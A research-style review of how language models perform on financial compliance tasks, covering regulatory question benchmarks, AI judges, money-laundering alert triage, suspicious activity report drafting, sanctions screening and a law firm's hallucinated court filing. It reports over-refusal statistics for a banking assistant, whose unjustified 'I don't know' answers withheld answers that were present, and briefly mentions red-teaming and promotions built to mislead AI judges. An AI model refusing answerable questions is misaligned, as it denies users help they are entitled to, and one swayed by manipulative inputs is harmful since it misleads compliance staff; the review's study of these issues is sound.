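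Most tests on financial rules used older or smaller models that anyone can download. Deußer and colleagues point out that compliance questions are often confidential, so many institutions cannot send them to an outside provider and must run a model on their own hardware. In practice this limits them to models of up to roughly 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading ones. Results for small models matter to those institutions, but they do not show what the best systems can do.

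### Answering from memory

Rakhmasari and colleagues collected the 1,868 questions that firms had sent to the EBA and another 270 sent to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which also publishes its answers. They put all 2,138 to two open models with 70 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Swiss model Apertus. Each prompt included the name of the legal act and the background but not the text of the law, so the models had to answer from memory. The researchers also instructed the models to say when they could not identify a provision.

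Three other language models marked each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the official one. For accuracy, Llama averaged 2.40 on the EBA questions and 2.27 on the ESMA questions, and Apertus averaged 2.13 and 1.94. A 2 means that the answer contains several substantive errors and a partly incorrect conclusion. Marks for completeness were also close to 2, but both models averaged more than 4 for staying on topic.

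These scores probably overstate how often the same models would fail on routine questions. Firms write to the authorities when a rule's wording is unclear, so the collection probably contains few questions as simple as whether a limit is €30 or €50. But compliance officers are also most likely to want help when the wording is unclear.

### Counting correct citations

Rakhmasari and colleagues also checked the answers' citations with a fixed rule that needs no AI judge. Software extracts the provisions that an answer cites and compares them with those in the official answer. Precision is the share of the answer's citations that also appear in the official answer. Recall is the share of the official answer's citations that the model's answer includes. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

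F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

One test question asks whether a firm must apply strong customer authentication when a customer pays by invoice and a credit line covers the payment. The official answer is yes. It cites Articles 97(1)(b), 4(3) and 4(5) of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, as well as an annex that this example leaves out for simplicity. One model replied in 24 words that Article 97(1)(b) applies. Its only citation is correct, so its precision is 1. It gave one of the three articles, so its recall is 1/3. Its F1 is therefore

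2 × 1 × 1/3 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5.

If the model had added four irrelevant citations, its precision would have dropped to 1/5 and its F1 to 0.25.

A correct answer can therefore score only 0.5, and a wrong answer such as "No, Article 97(1)(b) does not apply" can score the same because it cites the same article. A relevant provision that the official answer omits also counts the same as an invented one. A score of 0.5 does not mean that an answer is half right, although F1 can still be used to compare models on the same questions.

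The team used F1 to compare versions of a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on 100 questions that were not in its training data. One version was trained to imitate good answers. Three others were trained on pairs of better and worse answers, with planted errors in the worse ones, such as a citation of the wrong article.

| Version of Llama 3.2 | AI judges' overall mark (1–5) | Citation F1 | Citations per answer |
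|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.96 | 0.245 | Not given |
| Imitating good answers | 2.28 | 0.181 | 5.1 |
| Learning from pairs (three methods) | 2.06–2.09 | 0.223–0.229 | 1.6–1.9 |

The AI judges ranked the imitating version first, although its citations were the least accurate. Its marks rose by 0.53 for topic coherence, 0.42 for citation quality and 0.31 for completeness, but by only 0.02 for accuracy. On the invoice question, this version wrote 415 words with seven citations, suggested consulting the authorities and concluded only tentatively that authentication should apply. The judges still gave it a higher mark for citation quality than the correct 24-word answer.

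All four further-trained versions in the table cited less accurately than the original model. A separate version, trained only on pairs in which the worse answer named the wrong law, reached 0.251. With 100 test questions, the difference from 0.245 could easily be due to chance.

Larger models also make citation errors. *Cited but not verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is a study of research agents, which look up sources and write reports with references. According to a summary by Rakhmasari and colleagues, only 39–77% of the cited claims from frontier models were correct, and adding retrieval did not solve the problem.

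### Answering with the text supplied

Scores are much higher in tests that supply the relevant passage. Pall gave twelve models 406 questions on Indian securities and banking rules, each with a passage of 80 to 500 words that contained the answer. The models were mostly from 2025 or earlier. Accuracy ranged from 75% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 90% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash under a strict scoring method that compares an answer's words and numbers with a reference.

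The models averaged 84% on identifying the right rule or threshold and 78% on dates and versions. They did worst on calculations, such as the largest dividend a small bank may pay, averaging 67%. They averaged 92% on judging whether two passages contradict each other, but a model that always answered "no" would have scored 85%, because "no" was the correct answer to 53 of the 62 questions.

Pall also gave 60 of the medium and hard questions to one adult with no professional background in law or finance. This person scored 80%, within the range of the models' scores, and the difference from each model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The person answered all 11 interpretation questions correctly but only 9 of the 16 calculation questions. Once someone has found the right short passage, explaining what it requires may therefore not take much expertise.

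Finding that passage is the harder part in a real compliance department. The search system of Deußer and colleagues found 77% of the relevant passages, and most of its improvement came from two rounds of training. The first trained the legal model to recognise when a passage supports a claim, which raised its score from 26% to 50%. The second trained it to separate matching passages from others, which raised the score to 73%. However, a general-purpose search model about three times as large reached 76% without training on the rulebooks. A firm should therefore test an off-the-shelf search model before it pays for a specialised one.

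Deußer and colleagues also had to fix their benchmark before using it, because its original training and test questions came from overlapping sets of documents. A search model could have been trained on the same passages it would later have to find. To prevent this, they assigned each of the 40 documents to only one group. They still used the same group of documents to choose their training settings and to report results, so the 77% may be slightly too high.

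Training a model on one rulebook may not help it with another body of law. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions on the Abu Dhabi rules. After training, its answers covered 41% of the obligations in the retrieved passages, up from 30%. On questions about Australian court cases, the same training reduced coverage from 38% to 24%. A good answer need not reach 100%, because the retrieved passages may contain obligations that the question did not ask about. The drop on Australian law is still a reason for caution for a bank that wants one assistant for several countries.

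A refusal rate does not show whether the refusals were justified. One version of the banking system that Katerenchuk and colleagues tested answered "I don't know" to 13% of customers' questions. Only 56% of those refusals were correct. In the other cases, the passages contained the answer. In compliance work, an unnecessary refusal takes some of an employee's time, while an invented answer can lead to a breach. A firm may therefore reasonably accept many unnecessary refusals, but employees who keep getting them may turn to an unapproved chatbot.

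### A newer model on the AI Act

The AI Act test comes from regenold, a regulatory consultancy. Its experts listed up to five points for each question, and an answer counted as fully correct only if it contained them all. The organisers tested GPT-5.5 once with web search and once with simple retrieval, which gave it five excerpts. They also invited about 50 companies and other developers to enter specialised assistants, and five accepted.

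| System | Answers fully correct | Expected articles found | Expected paragraphs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90% | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 89% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89% | 99% | 90% |
| Pharos Labs | 89% | 95% | 94% |
| Antifragile AI | 81% | 92% | 71% |
| Anonymous company | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Unnamed search model from early 2025 | 71% | 83% | 54% |
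| Anonymous university laboratory | 63% | 88% | 66% |

Three of the five specialised assistants gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval, and the other two about matched it. Those two were better than GPT-5.5 at citing the exact paragraph, and Pharos Labs also cited few unnecessary provisions. GPT-5.5 gave roughly one extra reference for every expected one, so whoever checks its answers has more to read. Developers who expected to do badly may have declined to enter, so the specialised products on the market could be worse on average than these five.

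The unnamed search model, which is about a year older than GPT-5.5, gave fully correct answers to 71% of the questions. The two systems differ in more than age, but the gap in their scores shows why results from 2024 or early 2025 are a poor guide to current accuracy.

At 89% accuracy, about 12 of the 110 answers were incomplete or wrong. A department that asked 50 similar questions a week would receive five or six such answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the correct ones. The systems did worse on hard questions, where help would be most valuable. Across all eight systems, 31% of answers to questions that the experts rated hard failed on at least one point, compared with about 16% for easy and medium questions.

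Many of the failures were omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice. One question asked when a provider may use sensitive personal data to detect bias in a high-risk AI system. In 36 of 48 judgements across the eight systems, the answer left out the need to comply with data protection law. Another question was about a contractor that adapts a supplier's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. In 39 of 48 judgements, the answer did not give all the obligations of providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system).

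Some of the other failures reflect the test's design more than the systems' accuracy. The question with the most failures asked whether an AI system that only structures information or removes duplicates for a use on the Act's high-risk list is itself high-risk. The experts required a clear "no", and "not necessarily" counted as wrong. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this requirement may partly reflect the question writer's preference. The Act, as it stood in May 2026, treats systems on that list as high-risk whenever they profile people, so "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, and requiring a clear "no" rewards unwarranted certainty.

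The organisers also tested how the systems reacted to a user who doubted their answers. They placed each question after a longer conversation, then told the system that its answer might contain hallucinations and scored the revised answer. GPT-5.5 stayed at 89% with retrieval but fell from 89% to 85% with web search. The unnamed search model improved from 71% to 77%, probably because it had more mistakes to correct. Questioning an answer can therefore help with a weak system, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

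These results may not apply to banking. The test covered a single regulation, the AI Act, as it stood on 1 May 2026. A question about payments may depend on a directive, a technical standard, an authority's written answer and national law, any of which may have changed since.

### Judging broad standards

The tests above mostly have answers that an expert can list in advance. It is harder to test a model on broad standards such as the UK's Consumer Duty. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested models on whether promotions for cryptoassets were fair, clear and not misleading, as the FCA requires, and whether they met the Consumer Duty.

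The main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. It reached the intended verdict in 96% of cases about whether a promotion was fair, clear and not misleading, but in only 74% of cases about the Consumer Duty. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the Consumer Duty result runs from 62% to 87%.

The model nevertheless ranked the Consumer Duty cases well. Given one compliant and one non-compliant promotion, it would score the compliant one higher about 98% of the time. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from where it set the passing score. A firm could adjust that score, but only if it had enough reliably labelled promotions to work out what it should be.

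Sarkar also tested calibration, which is whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 promotions a 90% chance of being compliant, about 90 of them will be. The usual measure groups cases by stated probability and takes the average gap between that probability and the actual share in each group, weighted by group size. This gap was 22 to 27 percentage points, and adjusting the probabilities with 20 labelled examples reduced it to between 4 and 10 points. If a firm has a person review only the cases the model is uncertain about, a model that overstates its confidence will leave too few for review.

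A second model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, judged the same promotions. Sarkar measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.85 between the two models on the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard and 0.49 on the Consumer Duty. If each model passed half the promotions, they would agree on 50% by chance, and these values would mean they agreed on about 93% and 75% of cases. Switching from one model to the other could then change a firm's Consumer Duty verdict on about one promotion in four. Both models also became much less reliable on the Consumer Duty when promotions contained material meant to mislead the models.

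These cases are a weak substitute for real disputes. gpt-oss-120b wrote every promotion to fit a verdict specified in the prompt, and that verdict was treated as the correct answer. The same model was then the main judge, which may have made the cases easier for it. Sarkar alone was responsible for the labels, although he published his criteria before scoring and based the cases on summaries of FCA material. The 96% therefore measures how well the model recognised promotions written to be good or bad, not how often it would agree with the FCA.

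Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, used expert labels for a related task, detecting conversations with an AI assistant that break Chinese financial rules. Three financial experts labelled 1,020 synthetic exchanges, judging the user's question and the assistant's reply separately. In one example, a user asks how to make risk checks less sensitive for selected business partners and insists that the aim is not to bypass compliance. The experts initially agreed on 87% of the labels, then discussed the rest and discarded 30 exchanges they could not agree on.

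The scores are again F1, here multiplied by 100. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke a rule, and recall is the share of violations that the model flagged.

| Model | Questions | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard (8 billion parameters) | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 79 | 64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 61 | 53 |
| Flagging everything | 84 | 47 |

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how common violations are in the test, so the last row shows the score for a program that flags everything, calculated from the share of violations in the data. The experts found that 73% of the questions broke a rule, so flagging every question would give a precision of 73%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 84, which is higher than any of the three general models scored. Only 31% of the replies broke a rule, so flagging every reply would score 47, and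 the general models do better than that.

FinGuard, the team's own model, owes part of its lead to its training, because the same process generated its training examples and the test. Dou and colleagues, who mostly work at Alibaba, also tested it on 100 new questions based on policy documents from other sources. All 100 questions broke a rule, so false alarms were impossible, and FinGuard's F1 of 68 means that it caught 52 of them. After further training on those policies, it caught 88. Because the test included no harmless questions, FinGuard may have become better at recognising violations or just more likely to flag any question.

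### Whether AI judges are reliable

Language models marked most of the answers in these tests, since experts are expensive and a correct answer can take many forms. Rakhmasari and colleagues measured how well their three judges agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

The agreement score is 1 when two judges agree perfectly and about 0 when they mark at random. The three pairs of judges scored from 0.68 to 0.78 when marking accuracy. When marking citation quality they scored 0.41, 0.35 and 0.01, so one pair agreed hardly more than chance would predict. The judges received the official answer but not the law itself, so they had no text in which to look up a cited article that the official answer did not mention.

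The citation scores reported by Katerenchuk and colleagues may have a similar problem. GPT-4.1 scored three models' citations out of 100, giving the untrained model 80, the team's trained version 73 and itself 71. The team says the untrained model scored highest because it cited many passages regardless of relevance. If so, the scores reflected the number of citations rather than their accuracy.

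Changing the scoring method can also reverse a ranking. Pall scored the same answers by strict text matching, by a small AI judge, and by a lenient rule that accepted an answer if either of the other methods did.

| Model | Text matching | AI judge | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (9th) | 96.5% (joint 8th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% (3rd) | 88.6% (10th) | 98.0% (joint 1st) |
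| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) | 96.5% (joint 8th) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (joint 7th) | 98.0% (joint 1st) |

Across all twelve models, the rankings from text matching and from the AI judge showed no reliable relationship. Text matching can reject a correct answer because of its form. When a second person answered some of the questions to check the reference answers, text matching marked eight calculations as different from the reference. Pall reviewed all eight and found the results equivalent. Text matching may still be the right measure for a bank whose software needs answers in a fixed format, since that software would also reject correct answers in a different format.

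The AI judge, a 3.8-billion-parameter model called phi4-mini, also made mistakes. It sometimes disagreed with an earlier judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pall reviewed 174 of these disagreements and agreed with phi4-mini in 43% of them. In a sample of 64 cases where the two judges agreed, he accepted their verdict 89% of the time. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore useful evidence, but about one in nine of the marks they agree on would still be wrong.

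Automatic formulas can fail as well. Deußer and colleagues scored answers by how far the retrieved passages supported them (S), how far the passages contradicted them (C), and what share of the obligations in the passages they covered (O):

score = (S − C + O + 1) / 3.

Smaller language models estimated all three values. With retrieved passages, Qwen2.5 scored (0.89 − 0.19 + 0.30 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Without them, it scored (0.88 − 0.08 + 0.17 + 1) / 3 = 0.66, even though its answers misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. These answers covered fewer obligations, but they were so general that the passages rarely contradicted them, which offset most of the loss. A firm that relied on this score might conclude that it did not need retrieval.

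AI marking seems more dependable when each question has its own checklist. In the AI Act test, GPT-5.4 checked only whether an answer contained each point the experts had listed. A human reviewer examined 50 of its decisions, about half of them from cases with failures or inconsistent marks, and agreed with all 50. However, 15 of those decisions concerned tone rather than correctness. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, and models tend to favour answers from their own family, which is why Rakhmasari and colleagues chose judges from other families.

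Checklists take experts' time, and banks would need to update them as rules change. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, describes further obstacles from Commonwealth Bank of Australia's perspective. Before a bank can test a new model itself, it must complete security, supplier and data-handling checks, and developers release models faster than a bank can do this. Hudson instead combined 452 public tests into ratings for different areas of banking. Each test's weight is the product of how well it separates the best models, how many recent models have a score on it, and how recent those models are. A test with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054. Hudson acknowledges that specialised compliance tests get little weight as a result, because few developers report results on them.

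## Suspicious activity reports, alert review and sanctions screening

Staff who work on financial crime more often have to interpret customers' behaviour than rules. Published tests suggest that language models can greatly reduce the number of innocent customers sent for investigation, but that they also clear some people they should have stopped. Most of these tests use invented customers, because banks cannot publish real cases.

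### From an alert to a report

Suppose a café owner in the United States deposits $9,000 in cash into her account on each of four days in one week. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert because splitting cash into amounts just below a reporting threshold, known as structuring, is a common sign of money laundering. An analyst triages the alert by closing it, keeping the account under watch or escalating it. If the analyst escalates it, an investigator collects the account history, identity records and any news coverage, and compliance staff decide whether to file a suspicious activity report.

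*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes the US requirements for suspicious activity reports. A bank has 30 days from first detecting the activity to file a report, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report includes the suspect's details, a code for the type of activity, and a narrative explaining who did what, when, where and how. FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that receives the reports, estimates that the final stages of preparation take between 25 and 315 minutes.

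A language model can summarise the evidence behind an alert, recommend closing or escalating it, and write the narrative. According to Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings*, compliance staff still decide whether to file, as regulators expect.

Sanctions screening software compares the names of customers and payees with official lists of people and organisations that the bank must not serve, and puts possible matches in a separate alert queue. A level-1 analyst clears an alert if there is good evidence that the customer is not the listed party, and otherwise passes it to a level-2 investigator. Clearing a listed person by mistake is a sanctions breach.

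### Choosing which alerts to escalate

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tests whether a language model can triage money-laundering alerts. Its main dataset has 20,000 synthetic alerts and more than 16 million synthetic transactions, generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's confidential data. The study also uses a simulator that inserts known laundering patterns among ordinary payments.

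Their system gives the model numbered evidence, including bank policies, customer details, transactions and similar past cases. The model must cite this evidence in every paragraph and list any evidence that is missing or contradicts its recommendation. Software sends back any draft that cites a nonexistent item or gets an amount wrong. Finally, the system runs a counterfactual check, in which it changes or removes a key fact and tests whether the recommendation changes as it should.

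| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Citation validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – |
| Machine learning on account statistics | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | – |
| Machine learning on payment networks | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Language model with retrieval | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Full system with counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

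With a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.53, the full system would escalate 75 of every 100 suspicious alerts and miss 25, while also sending investigators about 67 innocent ones. The fixed rules would catch 78 but send about 355 innocent ones. The full system would therefore save investigators a lot of work but miss three more suspicious alerts. Its lead over conventional machine learning is less certain, because the paper gives no margins of error and does not identify the language models or the dataset used for the scores.

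Citation validity was 0.98, compared with an F1 of 0.62, but it measures only whether each cited item exists in the bundle. A high score is unsurprising because the software rejects drafts with invented citations. A stricter measure, the share of sentences whose cited evidence contains the names and figures they mention, was 0.88. Neither citation measure shows whether the evidence justifies the decision.

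In the café example, the model might cite the four deposits and the bank's policy on structuring, and recommend escalation. Both citations would be valid and every figure correct, but the recommendation would probably be wrong if the customer file showed that the café had banked similar takings every week for ten years. The model could just as easily make the opposite error, citing those ten years of takings and closing the alert without mentioning a new account that receives the money the next morning.

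A model may also base its recommendation on something other than the evidence it cites. Torres and colleagues tested for such "decorative citations" by removing an important cited item and running the model again. The full system scored 0.76, which suggests that it kept citing the missing item or failed to adjust its reasoning in roughly a quarter of cases.

### Drafting the narrative

Before building their own system, Naik and colleagues gave raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asked for a narrative. The drafts were coherent for simple cases, but in cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the models invented conversations and transactions, even when told to add nothing. Correcting the drafts used up any time saved. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may invent less.

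Co-Investigator AI divides the work among several programs. One organises the case data, and another masks sensitive details before they reach an outside language model. Conventional machine learning then ranks the likely types of crime, and a planning agent starts specialised agents to examine matters such as payment speed, location or disputed charges. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists. A drafting agent writes the narrative, a validation agent checks its names, dates and amounts against the original data, and an investigator edits the result. The validation agent's check is the best protection against invented transactions, but it cannot show whether the narrative interprets real ones correctly.

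Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper converts these ratings to 70% and 61% and concludes that the system saves investigators about 61% of their time. The ratings do not support that conclusion. The efficiency rating is close to the middle of the scale, and the same conversion would turn the lowest possible rating into a 20% time saving.

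The paper doesn't report measured drafting times, the number of invented or missing facts, how many drafts the investigators rated, or any scores for reports written without the system. It describes an automated comparison with investigators' own reports, scored partly by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but says only that the scores were consistently high. It is therefore unclear whether the system reduces invented facts, the problem that led the team to build it.

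### Matching names against sanctions lists

Banks usually screen names with fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are, for example by counting the letters that differ. It handles spelling mistakes well but does not account for what the words mean. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested language models on the same task. Both work at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in the paper are their own.

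The dataset started with 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists, covering ten countries. For each, GPT-4o wrote one variation that should match and one that should not. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited" but not "Haven Banking Co." Each name or address was paired with its two variations, an identical copy and an unrelated entry, making 2,756 pairs.

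Four large language models produced on average 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true ones. Smaller models found as many true matches and produced 80% fewer false ones. But the large models took about three minutes to compare 400 pairs, while fuzzy matching took 0.007 seconds. At the large models' speed, comparing one customer with a list of 7,000 names, one at a time, would take more than 50 minutes.

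Allen and Hatfield send only the difficult pairs to a language model. Software accepts exact matches and pairs with a fuzzy score above 98, and rejects pairs that score below 45. This cut the running time by 45% without reducing accuracy. They expect payment screening to need such a filter, while slower processes such as opening an account could use language models more freely.

The reduction in false matches depends on which matches count as false. The test treats "NVC International" and "NPC International" as different companies, but a clerk could easily mistype one letter, and a sanctioned company might change one on purpose, so a bank might prefer to investigate that pair. The test also left out people's names, which are harder to match because they often have several spellings in the Roman alphabet.

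In November 2026, *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested how three open models handled alerts on people's names. A bank could run all three on its own computers. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 12,200 synthetic customers from the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of these, 1,200 were listed people with their names written as a Turkish bank might record them. Fuzzy matching raised the alerts, and the models then applied a 291-word policy. The policy allowed them to clear a customer only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly different, and required them to ignore small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month.

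The table compares the models with a simple rule that checks only the date of birth. It leaves out a few listed customers whose data contained an error.

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers sent to level 2, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 0.6 |

Gemma sent 98% fewer innocent customers to level 2 than the rule did. Most of the models' advantage came from customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different surname, because the rule could not clear them by name.

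The data error initially made the models look safe. Huyut had given half of the listed customers a date discrepancy small enough to be ignored under the policy. In 21 cases, a programming mistake made it too large, so the date rule cleared those customers, as the policy required. The test counted these decisions as misses, which made the rule look about as unsafe as the models. The models therefore passed Huyut's preset safety test, which required evidence that they missed at most two percentage points more listed people than the rule did. When the faulty cases were excluded, none of the models passed.

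The models made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Huyut notes that language models made the same mistake in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public benchmark for matching sanctions records. Gemma mostly mistook reordered or misspelled names for different ones. Qwen wrongly cleared 24 listed people, and in 17 of those cases its own assessment of the name and date should have led it to escalate. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong. Software can catch this error by checking whether the decision follows from the assessment.

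Huyut suggests using ordinary software to compare the dates and the model only to judge names, though he did not test this combination. The models he tested were mid-sized and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may do better.

Even a perfect model could not have caught the listed customers for whom the software never raised an alert. Fuzzy matching missed about 83 of the 1,200 listed customers, several times as many as any of the models wrongly cleared. It found only 69% of the people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, and adding a search by similarity of meaning raised this to 74%. A bank with many such customers should probably improve its search before it automates the review.

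### Secrecy and outside AI services

In the United States, suspicious activity reports and any information that would reveal their existence are strictly confidential. A suspect who learned of a report could move the money or destroy evidence. Law360 explains that banks may share this information only in very limited circumstances, such as with a regulator, and that they remain responsible for keeping it secret when a language model processes it.

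A prompt such as "Draft a suspicious activity report on this customer" reveals the planned report to anyone who can read the prompt. Before using an outside service, a bank therefore needs to know whether the supplier stores prompts, which of the supplier's employees can read them and whether the supplier trains models on them. An analyst who pastes a draft into a personal chatbot account skips these checks.

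Masking names, as Co-Investigator AI does, reduces the risk but does not remove it. The supplier can still see that the bank is preparing a report, and an unusual combination of dates, amounts and type of business may identify the customer. A bank can avoid this disclosure by running an open model on its own computers. Turkish banks have another reason to do this, because they must keep their main and backup information systems in Turkey.

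Secrecy can also fail inside the bank. Both Co-Investigator AI and the system that Torres and colleagues built can draw on past cases. If a customer-service assistant searched the same store of cases, it could reveal a report to an employee with no right to know about it, or even to the customer. Torres and colleagues label each item with access rights and filter out forbidden items before they reach the model. This is safer than instructing the model not to disclose them, because the model cannot repeat a passage it never received.

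In a joint statement in September, FinCEN (2026) and the US banking agencies clarified that the rule still allows banks to talk to customers about potentially fraudulent activity. An assistant that drafts messages to customers therefore has to distinguish the suspicious payment, which the bank may discuss, from any report about it.

### What the authorities say, and what errors cost

AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that receives suspicious activity reports, has criticised banks' use of AI to write them. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said it did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports that contain a lot of data but little useful intelligence. According to industry sources cited in The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity reports*, AUSTRAC officials had met several banks and privately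 reprimanded a major one.

Banks have an incentive to file too many suspicious activity reports. A missed report can lead to a penalty, while an unnecessary one has little consequence for the bank beyond the time needed to write it, and language models reduce that time. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in US filings. A few large institutions file most of the reports, so an increase at one of them could noticeably raise the national total.

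Authorities can also use AI to read the reports. Brendan Thomas, AUSTRAC's chief executive, said in a 2026 speech that the agency uses language models to analyse reports and detect patterns. This may help the agency cope with the volume, but the models cannot supply a detail that the bank left out.

Some firms file too few reports. AUSTRAC found that 98% of Australian wealth management businesses filed none in 2025. Language models could help such firms recognise suspicious behaviour, and their extra reports would probably be more useful than extra reports from a bank that already files thousands.

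In the United States, no FinCEN rule expressly permits or prohibits AI-drafted narratives, according to Zyphe, a software vendor. FinCEN has relaxed its expectations about documentation. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains that banks need not document a decision not to file a report, and that a short statement will usually be enough if they do. This saves time, but if an AI agent closes an alert with only one line of explanation, the bank will have trouble checking later whether the agent was right, so banks that automate closures have good reason to keep fuller records than FinCEN expects.

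The UK's National Crime Agency asks for quality over quantity in suspicious activity reports (SARs). AAT Comment's *SARs Reporter Booklet highlights* summarises the agency's March 2026 advice, which is to explain in plain English why the activity is suspicious and to include accurate, relevant details. In August, the agency's magazine, *SARs in Action* (2026), discussed AI as a tool criminals use to get past customer checks.

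Errors in British reports can also last for years. The National Crime Agency holds more than 4.5 million reports, and accredited police and other law enforcement officers can search most of them. Customers usually do not know that a bank has wrongly reported them, so they cannot correct the error. If the facts in a report are accurate, an officer may at least see that the suspicion was weak. An invented fact is worse because it looks like evidence. Reports that lead to no immediate action often become useful when officers link them with other intelligence, so an invented payment to a named person could draw that person into an investigation years later.

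When a bank misses a report, an officer has no draft to check, and the laundering may continue for years. Banks can catch many invented facts by checking every name, date and amount in a draft against their records. To find missed reports, they have to reopen a large random sample of closed alerts. If one closed alert in 1,000 should have led to a report, a sample of 100 would contain no such case about 90% of the time. A bank would need to reopen about 3,000 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

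## Documented errors in real use

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a regulator penalising a bank or payment firm for following a language model's misreading of a rule. The best-documented errors come from a law firm that acted in a bankruptcy linked to alleged money laundering and a consulting firm that reviewed a government system for penalising jobseekers. Both advisers confirmed that they had used generative AI, and outsiders found the mistakes in both cases. Neither error arose in a bank's own compliance work, so these cases are only parallels.

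Most other evidence concerns what could go wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the OECD's distinction between an incident, such as a car crash, and a hazard, such as running a red light. The team, mostly from Bloomberg, red-teamed AI systems, which means they deliberately tried to provoke bad output. Existing filters missed most of the financial risks they tested. That result concerns hazards, as do the accuracy scores in the tests described earlier, because an incident requires someone to use the false answer.

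### A law firm's motion in the Prince Group bankruptcy

The Prince Group filed for bankruptcy in New York in April 2026. US prosecutors have charged its owner with offences including wire fraud and money laundering, which his lawyers deny. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell acted for people whom British Virgin Islands authorities had appointed to oversee the group's liquidated assets there, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026).

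On 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026). The misquotation is the most similar to a compliance error because it attributed false wording to a real rule.

Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, apologised to the judge in a letter on 18 April. He confirmed that the errors "include" AI hallucinations (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026), so some of the others may have been human errors. The firm rechecked its other filings in the case and said it found no more hallucinations.

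Sullivan & Cromwell said in its letter that it already had comprehensive AI policies and training requirements, as Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports. The firm also admitted that its standard review had missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. Nearly all the UK financial firms that completed the Bank of England's full survey also have written AI policies or principles, but this case shows that having a policy doesn't guarantee that errors will be prevented or caught.

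The errors came to light within nine days because the opposing lawyers had a strong motive to look up every citation. A compliance memo has no opposing side to check it, which probably helps explain why lawyers feature so heavily in public accounts of AI errors. Hardly a month passes without another attorney finding a hallucination in a court filing, according to Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability*.

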